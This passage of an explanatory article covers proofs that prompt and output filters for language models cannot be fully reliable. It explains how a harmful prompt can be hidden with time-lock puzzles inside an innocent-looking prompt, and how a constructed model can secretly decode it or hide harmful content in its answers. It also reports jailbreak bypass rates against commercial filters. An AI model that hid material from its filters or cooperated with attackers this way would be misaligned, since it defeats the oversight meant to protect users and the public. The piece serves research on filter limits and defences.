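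The theorem also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality and limits the attacker. The usual measure of a sticker on a road sign, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not obey the inequality. For text, the number of edited characters does, but it doesn't limit the attacker, because someone writing a jailbreak doesn't have to start from a harmless prompt and stay within a fixed number of edits.

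A detector that can decline to answer may offer a guarantee without any such limit. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) describe a method by Goldwasser and colleagues in *Lecture 18*, their notes from an MIT course. The method declines to answer if it finds two classifiers that both fit the training data but disagree about the new input. If the correct labelling rule is among the classifiers it considers, every answer it gives is right, because the correct rule also fits the training data and so must agree with the others whenever the method answers.

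The method may decline to answer too often. Marinov and Fitzgerald argue that it would rarely decline on ordinary inputs, but they consider only one pair of classifiers at a time, and the method declines if any pair disagrees. A large neural network can fit the same training images in so many ways that some pair of the resulting classifiers would probably disagree about almost any new image.

### Time-lock puzzles

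A proof about prompts has to limit something other than the attacker's changes, and *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) limits the filter's computing time. Operators usually want a filter that uses much less computation than the model it protects, since the filter has to check every prompt.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) compares it to a box that nobody can open before a certain time. To make one, a person multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and chooses another number, r. The solver has to square r a total of t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time:

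answer = r^(2^t) mod n

The puzzle's maker can find the answer much faster by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). Suppose p is 7, q is 11, r is 2 and t is 10, so n is 77. A solver who does not know p and q has to square ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 6 × 10 and gets a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2^4, or 16.

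In a real puzzle, the primes are hundreds of digits long, so nobody knows a practical way to recover them from n. The value of t can be in the billions, and many computers working at once do not help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Cryptographers assume, but have not proved, that there is no other shortcut, and decades of experience support the assumption. A large quantum computer could find p and q. Other researchers have designed puzzles that might resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues proved their main theorem only for the squaring puzzle.

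### Hiding a prompt inside another prompt

The theorem starts with any language model M and any program G that writes sufficiently varied innocent prompts. It states that there is a modified model, M′, and a program that writes hostile prompts, G′, with three properties:

- Each prompt from G′ hides a harmful prompt, and M′ responds as M would have responded to the harmful prompt.
- M′ almost always responds to prompts from G exactly as M would.
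- If the squaring puzzle is secure, no filter that is much faster than M′ can tell prompts from G′ and G apart much better than by guessing.

G′ first makes a puzzle and encrypts the harmful prompt, using the puzzle's answer as the key. It then processes the puzzle and the encrypted prompt so that together they look like a string of random digits. Finally, it writes an innocent-looking prompt, using these digits in place of the random choices a language model normally makes when it picks each token according to the probabilities it has calculated. If "poem" and "story" are equally likely, for example, a 0 can select "poem" and a 1 can select "story". Anyone who knows G can recover the digits from the finished text. M′ recovers them, solves the puzzle, decrypts the harmful prompt and responds to it.

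The finished prompt might be an ordinary request for a poem about autumn. It has no odd wording or improbable tokens, because G could have written the same text. If a filter could separate the two kinds of prompt, it could also tell a puzzle from random digits in less time than it takes to solve the puzzle, which contradicts the assumption that the puzzle is secure.

"Much faster" is a strict condition. If solving the puzzle takes t steps, the theorem covers filters limited to fewer than about t^c steps, for some unspecified constant c between 0 and 1. If t were a billion and c were 0.5, the limit would be about 32,000 steps. Commercial filters are usually far smaller than the models they protect, but a filter that used 1% as much computation as the model might still be too slow for the theorem to cover.

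The hidden message is also very short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of the security parameter, which sets the size of the puzzle's numbers. With a parameter of 1,024, for example, a message of log₂ 1,024 bits would have ten bits, enough to select a harmful prompt from a short list but not to spell one out. The innocent prompt has to be long, and a one-line question could not hide the puzzle. If r has 2,048 bits and each token can carry three, r alone takes up nearly 700 tokens, and the puzzle's other digits need more.

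Ball and colleagues prove stronger versions for a model that shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key for attackers to use. These versions allow longer messages and cover every filter that runs in polynomial time, including practical filters slower than the model. However, they require the model to cooperate with attackers more directly.

### Why inferring intent does not avoid the theorem

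The theorem makes no assumption about what a filter looks for. It holds for any definition of "harmful" and "benign", and limits only the filter's computing time. Ball and colleagues point out that it rules out a reliable filter based on the form of the text, which other researchers had suggested. It applies equally to a filter that estimates the sender's purpose. If such a filter flagged prompts from G′ noticeably more often than prompts from G, its verdicts would tell the two apart, which the theorem says no fast filter can do. For any fast filter, therefore,

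detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + a

where a is the small advantage over guessing that the theorem allows. If a is 0.1% and the operator sets the threshold to flag 1% of innocent prompts, the filter catches at most 1.1% of these hostile ones, whether it measures perplexity or asks a language model what the sender wants.

A prompt from G′ contains the harmful request, but a fast filter does not run long enough to read it. A dual-use request, by contrast, may give no sign of the sender's purpose. The theorem does not cover evidence from outside the prompt, such as an operator's check of the sender's identity.

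### Rewriting prompts and filtering answers

An operator could rewrite every prompt instead of trying to recognise the hostile ones. Changing the words would change the digits that M′ recovers and might destroy the puzzle. Ball and colleagues prove that hidden prompts can survive some kinds of rewriting, but only those that a watermark could also survive. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as a particular model's output.) They acknowledge that no existing watermark survives every kind of edit. A filter that thoroughly paraphrased each prompt might therefore defeat the construction, but it could also change what innocent users meant.

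The operator could also check the answer. The prompt-filter theorem does not rule this out, because M′ answers the hidden request in ordinary language. If the answer were a recipe for a nerve agent, an output filter could recognise it.

Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about output filters. For any model M, there is another model M′ whose answers are harmful by some measure, but no efficient filter can tell those answers from harmless answers by M. This holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. The proof uses the same method as before, except that M′ hides harmful material in an innocent-looking answer.

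This theorem depends on the measure of harm. Neither the model nor the filter can use that measure when the model answers, and calculating it may take far longer than either could run. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client. The harm might become clear only after a company adopted the plan. They acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise.

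The theorem also constructs a new measure of harm along with the new model, so it does not show that a filter would fail under a definition chosen in advance. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) observe in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that the developer often chooses the definition in practice. A developer can favour rules that a filter can check. Even then, a malicious model could lock a forbidden recipe inside a poem for its user to extract later. In the main version of the theorem, however, extracting it would take too long for any user. Ball and colleagues note that a weaker lock is possible, but it would hide the recipe only from correspondingly weaker filters.

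### From constructed models to deployed ones

The prompt-filter theorem shows that M′ exists, not that any model in use resembles it. Marinov and Fitzgerald's notes on a lecture by Gluch, who helped prove the theorem, state explicitly that it does not mean every deployed model can be jailbroken. Quanta Magazine goes much further, concluding that there will apparently always be a way through such defences.

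A model does not search its prompts for hidden digits and solve puzzles with them unless someone builds or trains it to. The theorem therefore matters most to a regulator or customer who wants to filter prompts for somebody else's model without knowing how it works, and less to a developer filtering prompts for a model it trained honestly.

Ball and colleagues concede that M′ is contrived but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network by exploiting a flaw that had seemed theoretical. Such cases are a reason to take the theorem seriously, but they do not show how likely a model like M′ is.

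*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, adds experiments with 1,097 jailbreak prompts and two small commercial filters. Llama Guard let through 34% of the prompts in plain text and between 66% and 88% in simple codes. ShieldGemma let through 79% in plain text and 78% to 92% in code. In a separate study, Fairoze and colleagues used a similar approach to get forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots, including Gemini and Grok.

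These experiments support the theorem's premise that a large model can decode text that a small filter cannot. They don't test its conclusion, because they used only simple codes. Fairoze told Quanta Magazine, "We didn't really use any actual cryptography." Text in a simple code looks nothing like an ordinary prompt, so a structural detector could flag it, and a slightly more capable filter could decode it.

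The theorem does not rule out a filter as capable as the model, but Marinov and Fitzgerald explain why such a filter may not help much. It would be expensive, and its developer would have to make sure it was trustworthy, which is the problem the filter was supposed to solve. If the developer succeeded, the operator could use the filter in place of the model. An attacker might also find inputs that fool the filter.

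The theorem also does not cover filters with access to the model's internals. M′ must decrypt the hidden prompt before responding, so the harmful request appears in readable form at some point in its computation. A probe on the model's activations might find it there without solving the puzzle. The theorem does not guarantee that a probe would succeed, but the possibility is a reason for auditors to ask for this access, as Ball and colleagues recommend. They also conclude that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability. This goes beyond their proof, which does not show that equal resources would be enough or that an honestly trained model needs them.

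Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a different limit, which applies however much computation a filter uses. If a model can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text is forbidden. No algorithm can do this for a rule against programs that would take a harmful action when run, because it would have to predict the behaviour of every possible program. A filter that blocked all the forbidden programs would also block infinitely many permitted ones. Amer and colleagues regard the work of Ball and colleagues as complementary, because it shows that an efficient filter may not exist even where a perfect one does.

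Neither result predicts how often a filter makes mistakes in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem counts possible texts and sets no minimum average error rate, so the infinitely many mistakes could all involve texts that no model is likely to write. They also show that monitoring a program as it runs can enforce some rules that inspecting its text beforehand cannot. If a rule lists the harmful actions and the monitor sees every action in time to stop it, the monitor can enforce the rule exactly without predicting what the program will do.
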